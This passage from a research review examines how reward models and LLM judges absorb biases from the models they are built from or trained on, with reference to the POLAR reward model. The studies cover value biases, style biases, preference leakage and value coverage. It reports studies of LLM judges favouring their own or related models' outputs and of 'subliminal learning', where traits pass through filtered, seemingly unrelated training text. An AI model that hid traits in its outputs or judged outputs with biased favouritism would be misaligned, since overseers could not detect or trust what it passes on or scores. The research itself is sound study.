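Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, trace part of the loss to annotators, who tend to prefer familiar text. They tested this on HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rate answers separately for correctness and helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of answers with equal correctness ratings, people tended to give the higher helpfulness rating to the answer to which a base model assigned a higher probability.

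*Verbalized Sampling* describes this preference as an extra term in the reward:

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α · log π₀(y | x) + noise.

Here r_true is the answer's real usefulness, and α measures the preference for typical text. The estimate of α was 0.57 when Llama 3.1 405B supplied the probabilities and 0.65 with GLM 4.5. Putting this reward into the formula for the best policy gives

π′(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x)^γ · exp(r_true(x, y)/β), where γ = 1 + α/β.

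Among equally useful answers, training therefore raises each starting probability to the power γ and rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose the base model gives one metaphor a probability of 30% and seven equally good ones 10% each. The first metaphor's probability rises to 56% at γ = 2 and 79% at γ = 3.

The evidence supports the direction of this effect better than its size. The estimates of α use log-probability per token, while the formula uses the whole answer, so one can't simply insert 0.57 to predict how much variety a real training run will lose. Equally correct answers may also differ in usefulness. Clear writing, for example, may be both more probable and more helpful, in which case part of α would reflect good judgement.

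*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* attributes the excess weight on majority opinions to a different part of the process, the KL penalty. For example, if 60% of annotators prefer answer A to answer B, the Bradley–Terry loss leads to a score difference of log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. A policy that starts at 50% for each answer and trains with β = 0.1 will then choose A 98% of the time. The two explanations are compatible, because the same exponent can amplify both a bias toward typical text and a modest majority.

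This sharpening reduces variety within each model, but it can make models either more or less alike. If every base model leans towards the river, sharpening moves them all closer to it. But if one base model shows a trait in 55% of its answers and another in 45%, sharpening at γ = 5 moves those rates to 73% and 27%, and the variance between the models grows about 21-fold. By this calculation, POLAR could learn more about some traits during pretraining from chat models than from their base models.

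Differences in style are consistent with this. *The Last Fingerprint* (2026) finds that em dash use varies sharply between developers, with none from Llama, and attributes the variation to choices in post-training. In a pool like POLAR's, such stylistic differences could obscure differences in ideas.

A model's writing and its judgement can also change by different amounts. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) reports that post-training makes a model's writing more predictable but barely increases its preference for predictable writing when it acts as a judge. So a chat model's narrow writing doesn't necessarily mean that its judgements are narrow too.

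### Why different developers' models converge

Developers train on overlapping web data, use one another's outputs and follow similar post-training methods. The evidence for each of these causes is uneven.

Web data alone can't explain why different language models keep using the same details in their stories. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) asked four models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute for 20,000 stories, using plain requests such as "Write a story". At least one of eleven words appeared in 88.3% of the stories. About half had a lighthouse, and more than a quarter had a character called Elias.

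The name Elias occurs 2.7 times per million words in a collection of recent novels, 4.0 times in the web fiction that Olmo 3 trained on, 53 times in Olmo's post-training stories, and 2,428 times in the stories the four models wrote. Only about 4% of the post-training stories contain any of the eleven words. The share rises from 3.0% in the instruction-tuning data to 8.0% in the DPO data and 10.9% in the reinforcement learning data.

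Post-training evidently amplified a rare pattern. Elias is not a typical name in novels or on the web, so a preference for typical text doesn't explain this well. Hamilton and Mimno suggest that models learn to avoid the copyrighted characters and adult content common in other post-training stories, which leaves the lighthouse as a safe choice, but they haven't tested this. They could inspect the training data only for Olmo, so the claim that the other three developers used similar preference data is an inference.

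Training on other models' outputs can narrow a model, as Olmo 3 Think shows. It would also make models from different developers more alike if those models copied the same few sources. Researchers could test this by training several base models on one teacher's answers, training copies of them on answers from separate teachers, and comparing the results. The study by Karouzos and colleagues covers only one model family, so it can't measure this effect.

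Shared web data is a more natural explanation for shared mistakes, since models get most of their factual knowledge from pretraining. But the exam studies didn't vary the pretraining data. Goel and colleagues found a weaker trend among models without instruction tuning, which suggests that post-training also contributes to the similarity. The most useful missing figure for POLAR is how much base models from different families differ in the values their text expresses, which can't be determined from chat models' metaphors or exam mistakes.

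### What this means for POLAR

The loss of variety in post-training mainly affects POLAR's references, which came from four post-trained models. Over many similar prompts, these references would repeatedly expose a policy to whatever habits the four models share.

Suppose 80% of the references for requests like the time metaphor use a river, all other metaphors count as a single alternative, and POLAR's score is 1.5 points higher when the candidate's metaphor matches its reference. A river answer then scores 0.9 points more on average. With β = 0.5, a policy that starts out using the river 80% of the time ends up using it 96% of the time. This calculation uses the formula for the best policy, and no one has measured the effect in POLAR. The calculation shows that references can make a policy more uniform even when they are no more uniform than the policy's own answers.

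The human rankings are a second way the model population could influence POLAR, since chat models probably wrote most of the ranked answers. If the annotators also preferred familiar text, they would tend to rank a typical answer best, and fine-tuning used the best-ranked answer as the reference.

The references are the easier of the two to fix, because a chat model can often give more varied answers than it does by default. *Verbalized Sampling* prompts a model for several answers and the probability of each. In creative writing, this made answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse and recovered about two-thirds of the base model's diversity. Much of the gain comes from asking for several answers at once. For jokes, the diversity score was 30.0 with single requests, 58.8 with a plain list and 62.5 with a list that included probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) also found that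 the method did about as well as just asking for all the answers.

Karouzos and colleagues conclude that changes at the time of use can't solve the problem alone, but the change they tested was switching off Think's reasoning, which restored almost no variety. A developer using POLAR could ask each reference model for a list of answers and pick one at random, though some of the extra answers might be worse. This would weaken the pull towards the most common answer, but the developer would still need references from people or very different models to get answers that none of the four models would write.

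## Do reward models take on the tastes of the models they are built from?

Reward models measurably take on the tastes of the models they are built from, and the clearest evidence concerns the language model that supplies the starting weights. Reward models built from Meta's Llama rank words about values differently from those built from Google's Gemma, even after training on the same human preferences. Models that write or label the training data also influence the reward model, but it is harder to tell whether that influence is bias or a fair response to better answers. Most of these studies look at one or two parent models at a time, so only some of their findings carry over to a pool of models.

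### Freedom or love

In 2025, Christian and colleagues had reward models score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Two of the models came from the same developer and were trained on the same preference data, but the one built from Gemma scored variants of "Love" highest, while the one built from Llama favored variants of "Freedom".

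In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested ten leading reward models, six built from Llama and four from Gemma, because a single pair could differ by chance. They wrote 54 prompts, half asking for the best thing in the world in various wordings and half asking for the worst. Scoring the whole vocabulary for every prompt would have been slow, so they scored words from lists compiled by psychologists. One list covers agency, which means pursuing one's own goals ("success", "skills"), and communion, which means relationships with others ("love", "friends").

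On prompts for the best thing, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. On prompts for the worst thing, both differences reversed. A model that merely gave high scores to familiar words would not show this reversal, because it would rank those words highly for both kinds of prompt.

The effect size, Cohen's d, was 0.40 to 0.43, so the two families overlap a lot. If the ranks followed two bell curves, a random draw from the higher one would beat a random draw from the lower one about 61% of the time. The difference is also relative, because communion words outnumbered agency words among the ten highest-scoring tokens in both families. On average, those tokens included five communion words and no agency words for the Gemma-based models, and 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words for the Llama-based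 models.

A second word list covers five moral concerns. When prompts asked for the best thing, Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher, while Gemma-based models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. When prompts asked for the worst thing, only the difference for care clearly reversed. For authority, loyalty and sanctity, the same family ranked the words higher both times, so those differences are weak evidence about values.

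### Tracing the difference to the base models

To find where the difference starts, Christian and colleagues compared the probabilities that the language models Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B gave to 82 agency and communion nouns as answers to the same prompts. The difference between the families appeared in both the chat models and the base models, which had no post-training.

They then treated the difference between two language models as a reward, using the formula that motivated POLAR, β · log(π′/π₀). Putting Gemma in the place of π₀ and Llama in the place of π′ gives the reward that would turn Gemma into Llama. The raw ratio can be enormous for junk tokens that neither model would ever write, so they weighted it by the token's average probability:

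score = ½(p + q) · (log q − log p),

where p is Gemma's probability for the token and q is Llama's. A word with a probability of 40% under Llama and 10% under Gemma scores 0.35. A junk token at one in a million under Llama and one in a billion under Gemma has a larger log ratio, 6.9 against 1.4, but its score is only about 0.000003.

Of the 85,517 tokens that the two models share, "Freedom" scored highest and "Love" scored second lowest, above only a pair of asterisks used for bold text. "Freedom" also beat "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 chat models, which ranged from 1 to 70 billion weights, and the gap mostly grew with size. These results are weaker evidence than 21 independent tests would be, because they reuse the same ten models and the same prompt, but they make it unlikely that the difference is a quirk of two small models.

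### How much human data removes the difference?

The ten public reward models had different developers and training methods, so Christian and colleagues also trained their own from the small Llama and Gemma chat models, using identical data and settings. On a dataset of about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap between the two reward models was widest at the start, narrowed over roughly the first 4,000 of 9,578 training steps, and then persisted. The two moved towards each other as the Gemma-based model raised its scores for agency words such as "choice" and the Llama-based model raised its scores for communion words such as "families".

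With a second dataset, they varied the amount of data from 13,000 to 106,000 pairs. It took about 100,000 pairs to bring the two families close together. That threshold is rough, since it rests on a handful of runs, and two further results suggest that it isn't general:

- A reward model built from Qwen2.5-3B leaned towards communion even more than the Gemma-based one. Its gap with the Llama-based model was still open after 106,000 pairs.
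- Two public reward models of a design called GRM, one built from Llama and one from Gemma, still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 pairs. GRM adds a training term that preserves the starting model's ability to write text, which might also preserve its tastes. No one has tested that explanation separately.

All the controlled runs used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on. This could make a starting model's tastes last longer than training all the weights would. Most of the evidence also comes from one-word answers. In their earlier work, Christian and colleagues searched for high-scoring answers of several tokens and found similar patterns, but preferring the word "freedom" is still very different from preferring, say, advice that puts independence first. They didn't train a chat model with these reward models to see whether its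 answers changed.

Starting weights affect more than word preferences. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained reward models from several chat models on the same preference data and tested whether they could pick the one right answer out of four. The best one built from Llama 3.1 8B scored 89.6% on safety and 61.7% on mathematics, while the best one built from Qwen 2.5 7B scored 79.8% and 71.6%. The safety test mostly measures whether a reward model scores a refusal above answers that comply with a harmful request, so a ten-point difference there is closer to a difference in values than anything in the word lists.

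No comparable measurement exists for POLAR, which started from InternLM2.5. Its 150,000 human rankings exceed the 100,000 pairs that made Llama and Gemma converge, but the Qwen results show that the number needed depends on the starting model. The one-word test would also need to change, because POLAR's scores depend on the reference. A tester would have to try several references and look for words that score well against all of them.

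### Do reward models favour particular writing styles?

Malik and colleagues also checked whether reward models favour text written by the model they were built from. They collected eight language models' answers to 977 prompts, then ranked them with reward models built from Llama, Qwen and Tulu 3, a family of chat models that the Allen Institute for AI built on Llama 3.1. Each group of reward models ranked answers from its own base model, or from that model's close relatives, slightly higher than the other groups did.

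Every group ranked the same answers, so the quality of the answers can't by itself explain why the groups disagree. Without that comparison, a Qwen-based reward model that ranked Qwen's answers first might simply be right that they were the best. Reward models also leaned toward their own base model's answers when they had the same preference data. The data had an effect too, since training on a dataset that included many of Tulu's answers raised the rank of Tulu's answers.

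Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, measured style differently. They calculated how probable each of 4,800 answers to real user prompts was under each of ten language models. They then subtracted the median for the other nine models from each model's figure, so a positive result means the text is more typical of that model than of the others. Finally, they correlated this measure with the scores from five reward models. The table compares the correlation for each reward model's own base model with the one for Qwen2.5-7B.

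| Reward model | Base model | Own base model's style | Qwen2.5-7B's style |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.11 | 0.27 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | Qwen3-8B | 0.06 | 0.24 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | Qwen3-0.6B | −0.05 | 0.37 |
| DeBERTa | DeBERTa | not measured | 0.18 |

All five reward models gave higher scores to text typical of Qwen2.5-7B, and none of the four whose base model was measured favoured its own base model's style as much. Starting weights therefore can't be the main cause. Fein and colleagues suspect the cause is the preference data, which often contains answers from these model families. The effect is modest. A correlation of 0.37 accounts for about 14% of the variation in the ranking of scores, and the average correlation across all ten styles, about 0.1 in absolute value, accounts for about 1%.

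Answer quality could also explain the pattern. The answers came from 24 models of varying ability, and Qwen2.5-7B may give relatively high probabilities to text that is clear and correct. A reward model that scored good answers highly would then appear to favour Qwen's style. Unlike the comparison by Malik and colleagues, this one can't rule out that explanation, because the five reward models agree. It is stronger evidence that style and reward are correlated than that reward models misjudge style.

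### Language models as judges

Researchers have found that language models acting as judges can recognise their own text and tend to favour it. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) asked whether a judge also favours other models trained on its text.

One study had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 prompts, then trained a separate copy of a base model, called a student, on each set of answers. The three original models then judged the students' answers against each other. The preference leakage score measures how much more each judge favours its own student than another judge does. Suppose GPT-4o gives its student a 60% win rate over Gemini's student, while Gemini gives GPT-4o's student only 40%. The average is 50%, each judge rates its own student 10 points above that average, and the leakage score is 10/50, or 20%.

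With Mistral-7B as the student, the score was 23.6% for GPT-4o and Gemini, 16.4% for Llama and Gemini, and −0.1% for GPT-4o and Llama. A larger Qwen student gave a similar pattern. GPT-4o and Llama could both be biased despite their near-zero score, because if they favoured the same style, they would agree about the two students and the score would be zero. The measure misses any bias that two judges share, much as POLAR's pretraining misses whatever the whole pool shares.

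Li and colleagues also varied how closely the judge was related to the model that wrote the training data:

| Relationship between judge and writer | Leakage score |
| --- | --- |
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Writer had learned from the judge's answers | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same family and series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 | 2.8% |

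A model's training history mattered more than who developed it. A Mistral model trained on GPT-4o's answers passed on nearly as much of the bias as GPT-4o did, while an older GPT model hardly favoured GPT-4o's student. Counting model families, as the diversity measures for POLAR's pool do, would give the wrong answer in both cases.

The leakage score fell to 5.2% in another version, where the students first learned from human-written answers and the judge's model only chose between pairs of answers for direct preference optimisation. In this setting, a model passed on more of its taste by writing the training answers than by labelling them.

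The judges couldn't reliably recognise their students' answers when asked, but a small classifier could tell the three students apart 82.4% of the time. Judges may therefore respond to features that they can't use to name the writer. When another model rewrote the answers to remove their style, the score for the GPT and Gemini pair fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Removing the formatting instead lowered it to 9.8%.

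### Is self-preference just good judgement?

A judge that prefers its own answers may be right to do so, since a strong model is likely to be both a good writer and a good judge. Raw win rates therefore can't show whether the preference is a bias. Comparing two judges on the same answers, as Li and colleagues did, removes any quality difference that both judges detect, but one judge may still detect real merits that the other misses. If Gemini's student writes better explanations and only Gemini detects this, the leakage score will rise even though Gemini's preference is correct.

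Li and colleagues had GPT-4 judge answer pairs that people had already judged, in which one answer came from a model trained on GPT output. They compared how often GPT-4 chose the related model's answer when people preferred the other one with how often it made the opposite mistake. The first mistake was more common by 17.8 percentage points. Adjusting GPT-4's scores with a separate set of examples reduced the difference to 7.3 points. Goel and colleagues found that judges also favour models that make similar mistakes to their own, even after controlling for accuracy.

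At least for this judge, then, some of the favouritism departs from human preferences. People have their own biases towards style and length, though, so departing from their judgements isn't always an error. Math questions with definite answers showed the least leakage, and writing and programming questions showed more. Values questions rarely have an agreed answer, so this kind of bias would be both likely and hard to prove there.

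### Matching the reward model to the policy

The relationship between a reward model and the policy it trains can matter more than the reward model's accuracy. Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train the same policy, Tulu 3 8B, with reinforcement learning. Before this training, the policy's average benchmark score was 54.1. They also tested each reward model by having it pick the best of 16 answers without changing the policy. The table leaves out three reward models that scored poorly on the accuracy test.

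| Reward model built from | Preference data | RewardBench 2 | Best of 16 | After reinforcement learning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tulu 3 8B (9 models) | Tulu, alone or with Skywork | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Tulu 3 8B (2 models) | Skywork only | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct (3 models) | Tulu, alone or with Skywork | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

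The Llama-based reward models were the most accurate and the best at picking from a fixed set of answers, but they barely improved the policy. Weakening the KL penalty didn't close the gap. The mismatch is surprisingly narrow, because Tulu 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct share a base model and differ only in their post-training.

This result comes from only three mismatched reward models, so it shows that lineage can matter but not how often it does. It also doesn't establish the cause. One possibility is that a reward model scores text more reliably when the text resembles what its starting model would write, and that any unreliability then leads to worse results from reinforcement learning.

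POLAR's results don't fit a simple rule that a reward model and policy must share a lineage. Although POLAR-7B started from an InternLM model, it raised the benchmark average of Llama-3.1-8B by 9.0 points and that of InternLM3-8B by only 6.7. Llama started lower and had more room to improve, but the result still raises the possibility that pretraining on many models' text makes a reward model less dependent on its own lineage, which would be an advantage of a mixed pool. POLAR's use of references could also explain the result, since they give it something to compare an unfamiliar answer with. Dou and colleagues didn't test InternLM2.5 on policies from several families without first pretraining it on the pool, so the effect of the pool can't be separated from that of the references.

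### Can traits pass through unrelated text?

Models can also pick up traits from text that has no visible connection to those traits. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. In the basic experiment, they told a teacher model to love cats and had it write lists of numbers. They discarded any output that contained anything other than numbers, then trained a student model on the remaining lists. The student became more likely to name cats as its favourite animal. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) confirms the general result for Qwen2.5-7B.

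The leading theoretical explanation relies on teacher and student having the same initial weights. Imitating any of the teacher's output then tends to move the student's weights towards the teacher's, and the trait comes along. Cloud and colleagues found little transfer between different models, which would mean that a pool of mixed families offers some protection. Later tests mostly agree that transfer between families is weak, but not that it is impossible:

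- *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer of three animal preferences between OLMo and Qwen in either direction.
- *Beyond Owls* (2026) tests a skill, counting letters, with a teacher's answers to ordinary instructions as the training text. The skill improved in a student built from the same Qwen model. A student from Nvidia's Nemotron family scored 9.5%, against 9.3% for a control.
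- *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes training on a million number lists from a cat-loving Qwen model. A Llama student went from naming cats in none of 1,000 answers to naming them in a few percent. A Qwen student named them in 57% to 80%.

In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) made the most systematic comparison. They trained many small students and counted those that gave the teacher's favourite animal a higher probability than any control student did. Among Pythia models, 97% of students met this criterion when teacher and student were the same model, and the median rise for those students was 35.3 percentage points. Between Pythia and OLMo, which have different architectures, 14% met it, with a median rise of 2.5 points. Shared weights therefore aren't necessary, but they make a large difference. Some of the strongest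 results between different models came after so much training that the students had got worse at language.

The effect can be fragile even within one model. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that it disappeared when they trained all the weights instead of a LoRA add-on. It also depended on the prompt. In one setting, a Qwen student named wolves in 50.4% of answers when tested with the system prompt used in training, and in 12.9% without it. Tang and colleagues did get transfer when training all the weights of a small Pythia model, so LoRA can't be the whole explanation.

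Numbers are an extreme case, and the models in a pool write mostly ordinary prose. According to *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, earlier experiments found that traits pass between model families more readily through natural language. Prose can carry more visible hints that a filter might miss, such as a slightly warmer tone whenever animals come up.

### From one parent to a pool

Starting weights can make a reward model lean in one direction, such as towards "Freedom". The derivation for POLAR's pretraining implies that a difference between models in the pool instead makes the score depend more on whether a candidate agrees with the reference.

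As an invented example, suppose POLAR's 11 Llama models name freedom as the greatest thing 60% of the time and the other 173 do so 10% of the time. If the reference names freedom, the optimal score is 0.74 higher for an answer that also names it than for one that doesn't. If the reference names something else, the optimal score is 0.15 lower for an answer that names freedom. Only 13% of references from this pool would name freedom, so the two effects nearly cancel, leaving an average penalty of 0.04. Llama's taste would make POLAR more sensitive to the topic without making it favour freedom. The policy's taste would then depend mainly on the references and any preference left over from InternLM2.5.

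The results on preference leakage and subliminal learning come mostly from models that learn to write like their teachers, so they apply better to GRAM, which also learns to write answers, than to POLAR. In experiments by Li and colleagues, leakage rose with the share of training text from the related model, and there was no threshold below which it vanished. The model family that supplies the most text would therefore have the most influence, while opposite tastes in different families would partly offset each other.

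A hidden signal in the text could still help POLAR identify which model wrote it. Tang and colleagues found that in Pythia models the frequencies of the numbers alone accounted for 40% to 92% of the transfer. POLAR could learn to associate such frequencies with one model without acquiring any preference for the animal that model favours.

Leakage is a more immediate concern for POLAR's test results, because GPT-4o wrote some of the references and a language model judged the conversation benchmarks. The 23.6% score for direct imitation can't be applied to reinforcement learning, but repeating the tests with judges unrelated to the four reference models would show how much of the gain depends on the judge.

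Developers could separate the starting model's influence from the pool's by repeating any comparison of pools with several starting models, such as Llama, Gemma and Qwen models of similar size. If the Llama and Gemma versions still differed on agency and communion after the same pretraining, that difference would have come from the starting weights.

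## Which human preferences go missing, and what brings them back?

Chat models seldom write answers that express traditional or security-minded values, though many people choose such answers when offered them. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*. They surveyed 15,000 people and gave the same requests to 21 language models. They also found a remedy, asking one model for several answers that reflect diverse values, and tested it on preference data, where someone chooses between answers. Pretraining like POLAR's involves no such choice, and the same remedy could backfire there unless developers adapt it.

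### What people chose

The study uses two dimensions that Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey, a long-running international opinion survey:

- Traditional versus secular-rational values. The traditional end emphasises religion, family ties, national pride and deference to authority. The secular-rational end emphasises reason, individual choice and openness to social change.
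- Survival versus self-expression values. The survival end puts economic and physical security first and goes with low trust of outsiders. The self-expression end emphasises personal autonomy, tolerance, environmental protection and a say in public decisions.

The polling firm YouGov recruited nationally representative samples of 3,000 adults each in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday requests from a set of 60, such as "Help me talk to my mom", and picked the best of four short answers to each. Zhang and colleagues had selected three of the answers by hand, one for each end of a value dimension and one balanced between them. The fourth was the default answer from Meta's Llama-3.3-70B. About 70% of the requests concerned one of the two dimensions above, and the rest concerned individualism or gender roles.

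A secular-rational or self-expression choice scored 1, a balanced choice 0.5, and a traditional or survival choice 0. Each person's average scores gave their position on the two dimensions. Most people were near the middle, but every country had many people towards each of the four corners. The countries looked much alike, even though the two dimensions come from research on differences between countries. Zhang and colleagues suggest the countries were similar because the requests were mundane and not political. For such requests, building a separate model for each country would miss most of the disagreement.

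### What the models wrote

Each of the 21 models answered every request 20 times. GPT-4o then judged whether each answer was closer to one end of the dimension than the balanced answer people had seen. On answers with known labels, GPT-4o's accuracy varied by language, from 80% to 84% for traditional versus secular-rational values and from 88% to 91% for survival versus self-expression values.

The models' scores fell almost entirely on the secular-rational and self-expression side in English, and were slightly more spread out in French, Italian and Portuguese. In Hindi, some models moved towards traditional and survival values. For example, when Zhang and colleagues asked a small Llama model to introduce a paper on Wikipedia, its English answer praised inclusivity and civic engagement, while its Hindi answer stressed free access and saving time. The same model can therefore express different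 values in different languages, which gives developers a possible source of variety.

The judge's errors don't explain the English result. If it had randomly mislabeled 18% of secular answers as traditional, it would have found a traditional answer in more than half of all sets of four. It found one in 15% of them. The judge could still have missed some mildly traditional answers, which would make the gap look larger than it is.

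### How much does the 41% figure show?

The study's headline result is that the models' English answers match only 41% of human preference scores. To calculate this, Zhang and colleagues took the lowest score any model reached on each of the two dimensions and counted the people who scored at least that high on both.

The figure leaves out every case in which someone picked the default Llama answer. People did so more often than the 25% expected by chance: 61% of the time in the United States, 53% in Italy, 51% in France, 45% in Brazil and 35% in India. Zhang and colleagues excluded these choices because the default answer usually leaned secular-rational or self-expressive, so that side often had two answers while the other had one. Including the default shifts scores towards self-expression, though many people in every country still fall on the survival side. People may also have picked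 the default for reasons unrelated to values, since it was a plain answer and the others came from a prompt asking for contrasting perspectives.

Second, each person's score rests on few choices. If the two dimensions had equal numbers of requests, a typical participant saw about seven for each, and a typical American had only about three left after the default choices were excluded. Someone picking at random among three answers, three times per dimension, would score at or above the midpoint on both dimensions about 40% of the time. So if the lowest model scores were near the midpoint, people with no stable values could produce a figure like 41%. People surely do have stable values, but the 41% is poor evidence of how many people the models fail to serve.

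The evidence about the models is firmer because it doesn't depend on the human scores. When a model wrote four separate answers to a request, at least one expressed traditional values in only 15% of cases, and at least one expressed survival values in 30%, averaged over the 21 models. Raising the sampling temperature, which makes word choice more random, didn't reliably increase these rates.

### Why missing answers hide preferences

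Suppose someone who has lost a parent wants a reply that draws on their faith. If all four candidate answers are secular, they have to pick a secular one. The data then show which secular answer they liked best, but not that they wanted a religious one. A reward model trained on this choice can learn about tone or length but not about faith. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to write the chosen answers, would teach it to give this person secular replies.

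At 15% coverage, this happens in 85% of sets for someone who always prefers a traditional answer. Recruiting more varied annotators doesn't help, because they would choose from the same candidates.

Zhang and colleagues changed how the candidates are written by asking a single model for four answers at once and telling it that they should "represent diverse values", without naming any. Coverage of traditional values rose from 15% to 60%, and coverage of survival values from 30% to 53%. They call the method negatively correlated sampling, because one kind of answer in the set makes another of the same kind less likely.

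The instruction almost certainly makes traditional answers more common, as well as spreading them more evenly across sets. If each separate answer had the same chance of being traditional, coverage of 15% would imply a chance of about 4%. Spreading those answers out so that no set contained two would raise coverage to only 16%. Coverage of 60% requires at least 15% of all answers to be traditional.

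### Can training recover the missing values?

To test whether coverage affects what a model learns, Zhang and colleagues used prompts from PRISM, a dataset of conversations about values and other topics with people from 75 countries. They made three versions of the data, with candidate answers from:

- Llama-3.3-70B, sampled separately each time;
- the 21 models that originally answered PRISM's users, an older set than the 21 in the survey;
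- Llama-3.3-70B, asked for four answers with diverse values.

A GPT-4o judge then played an annotator who always prefers, for example, the most traditional answer. Zhang and colleagues adapted two Llama chat models to its preferences with four methods. Prompt steering showed the model ten examples of chosen answers without changing its weights. The other methods were supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the chosen answers, DPO on chosen and rejected pairs, and group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning in which the judge supplied the reward. DPO and GRPO started from the SFT model.

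The win rate is how often the judge prefers the adapted model's answer to the original model's, so 50% means no change. Each cell gives the result for the 8-billion-weight model, then the 70-billion one.

| Target value and method | One model, separate answers | 21 models | One model, diverse values |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Traditional, prompt steering | 49% / 51% | 51% / 52% | 53% / 59% |
| Traditional, SFT | 50% / 50% | 56% / 54% | 70% / 71% |
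| Traditional, DPO | 49% / 50% | 56% / 53% | 81% / 82% |
| Traditional, GRPO | 51% / 62% | 58% / 59% | 83% / 79% |
| Survival, prompt steering | 40% / 43% | 49% / 52% | 43% / 53% |
| Survival, SFT | 47% / 52% | 61% / 60% | 74% / 78% |
| Survival, DPO | 51% / 58% | 62% / 60% | 81% / 85% |
| Survival, GRPO | 49% / 57% | 65% / 62% | 80% / 88% |

The diverse answers gave the best result in every row except the one for survival values with prompt steering on the smaller model. They also helped with values that models already express. Averaged over the three fine-tuning methods and both model sizes, the win rate rose from 51% to 61% for secular-rational values and from 56% to 80% for self-expression.

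The middle column gives the closest published evidence on how a larger pool of models affects learned values. By the same average, going from one model to 21 raised the win rate from 52% to 56% for traditional values and from 52% to 62% for survival values. It made no difference for the other two. Zhang and colleagues describe the 21-model data as a failure, which is a little harsh for survival values. But using one model with a better instruction raised the win rates much further, to 78% for traditional values and 81% for survival values. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the 21 models had different instructions and a 256-token limit.

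The GRPO comparison is also flawed because Zhang and colleagues often used a stronger KL penalty with ordinary candidate answers than with diverse ones. They did this because training on the ordinary answers tended to collapse into refusals. For survival values on the smaller model, the penalty was four times as strong. For traditional values, both versions from a single Llama model used the same penalty, and the win rate still rose from 51% with ordinary answers to 83% with diverse ones, so the penalty isn't the main cause of the improvement.

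The same judge picked the training answers and scored the results, so the test shows whether a model can learn the judge's preferences, not whether religious or security-minded people would like the new answers. The judge could reward a caricature of those people's views. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their negative result is stronger than their positive one, which covers only these two dimensions.

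### The Community Alignment dataset

Zhang and colleagues then used the method to collect choices from real people. Their open dataset, Community Alignment, has 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 annotators in the same five countries, and 66% of them are in languages other than English. For 2,582 prompts, at least ten people judged the same answers, so researchers can see how much people disagree about a single request.

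One Llama model wrote all the candidates. That limits the range of ideas, but it also means a reward model trained on these pairs can't lower its loss by recognising a favourite model family.

Some groups are still missing or underrepresented. Annotators needed basic English, many over 55 struggled with the software, and 69% of the Indian annotators were men. In France, half had at least some graduate education. The ready-made prompts also left out politics, physical and mental health, and human rights, though annotators could raise their own topics. Zhang and colleagues offer smaller subsets balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, but they couldn't balance education.

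### Would the result carry over to pretraining?

These experiments concern candidate answers and preference labels. They apply quite directly to POLAR's 150,000 human rankings, because chat models probably wrote most of the ranked answers. POLAR's pretraining, however, learns from differences between models rather than from anyone's choices. The same values would go missing there only if two things were true.

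The first is that the models express a rare value at similar rates. Suppose 10% of the pool's answers are traditional. If the rate has a standard deviation of only 3 percentage points across models, a traditional candidate leads by just 0.10 when the reference is traditional. If instead a tenth of the models write traditional answers 55% of the time and the rest do so 5% of the time, the average is still 10%, but the lead is 1.47. The survey reports coverage only as averages over models, so it can't show which case is closer to reality.

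The second is that base models, which wrote nearly all of POLAR's pretraining text, are as uniform as chat models. Base models probably write religious and traditional text, because the web contains plenty of it. But POLAR's prompts are the openings of documents, and if an opening comes from a sermon, every model in the pool is likely to continue it as a sermon. The value expressed in the continuation then depends on the document and doesn't help identify which model wrote it. POLAR could train on a lot of religious text and still not learn to prefer a religious answer to a secular one.

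For the same reason, asking each model to express diverse values could harm POLAR's pretraining. If every policy varies its values from one text to the next, values no longer help identify which policy wrote a text, and the reward model is less likely to learn to detect them.

Developers could fix this by making the instruction part of the policy. "Llama answering with traditional values" and "Llama answering with secular values" would count as two policies, each writing its own matching pair. The two would differ in values but share Llama's style, so the reward model couldn't use style to tell them apart. Nobody appears to have tried this. It would work better with chat models than with base models, which don't reliably follow instructions.

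### Does pretraining on human text help?

Developers could also avoid the problem by pretraining on text written by people. Fan and colleagues trained a reward model to recognise the true continuation of a web page's opening, and got their best results when the model had to pick it out from 31 wrong ones.

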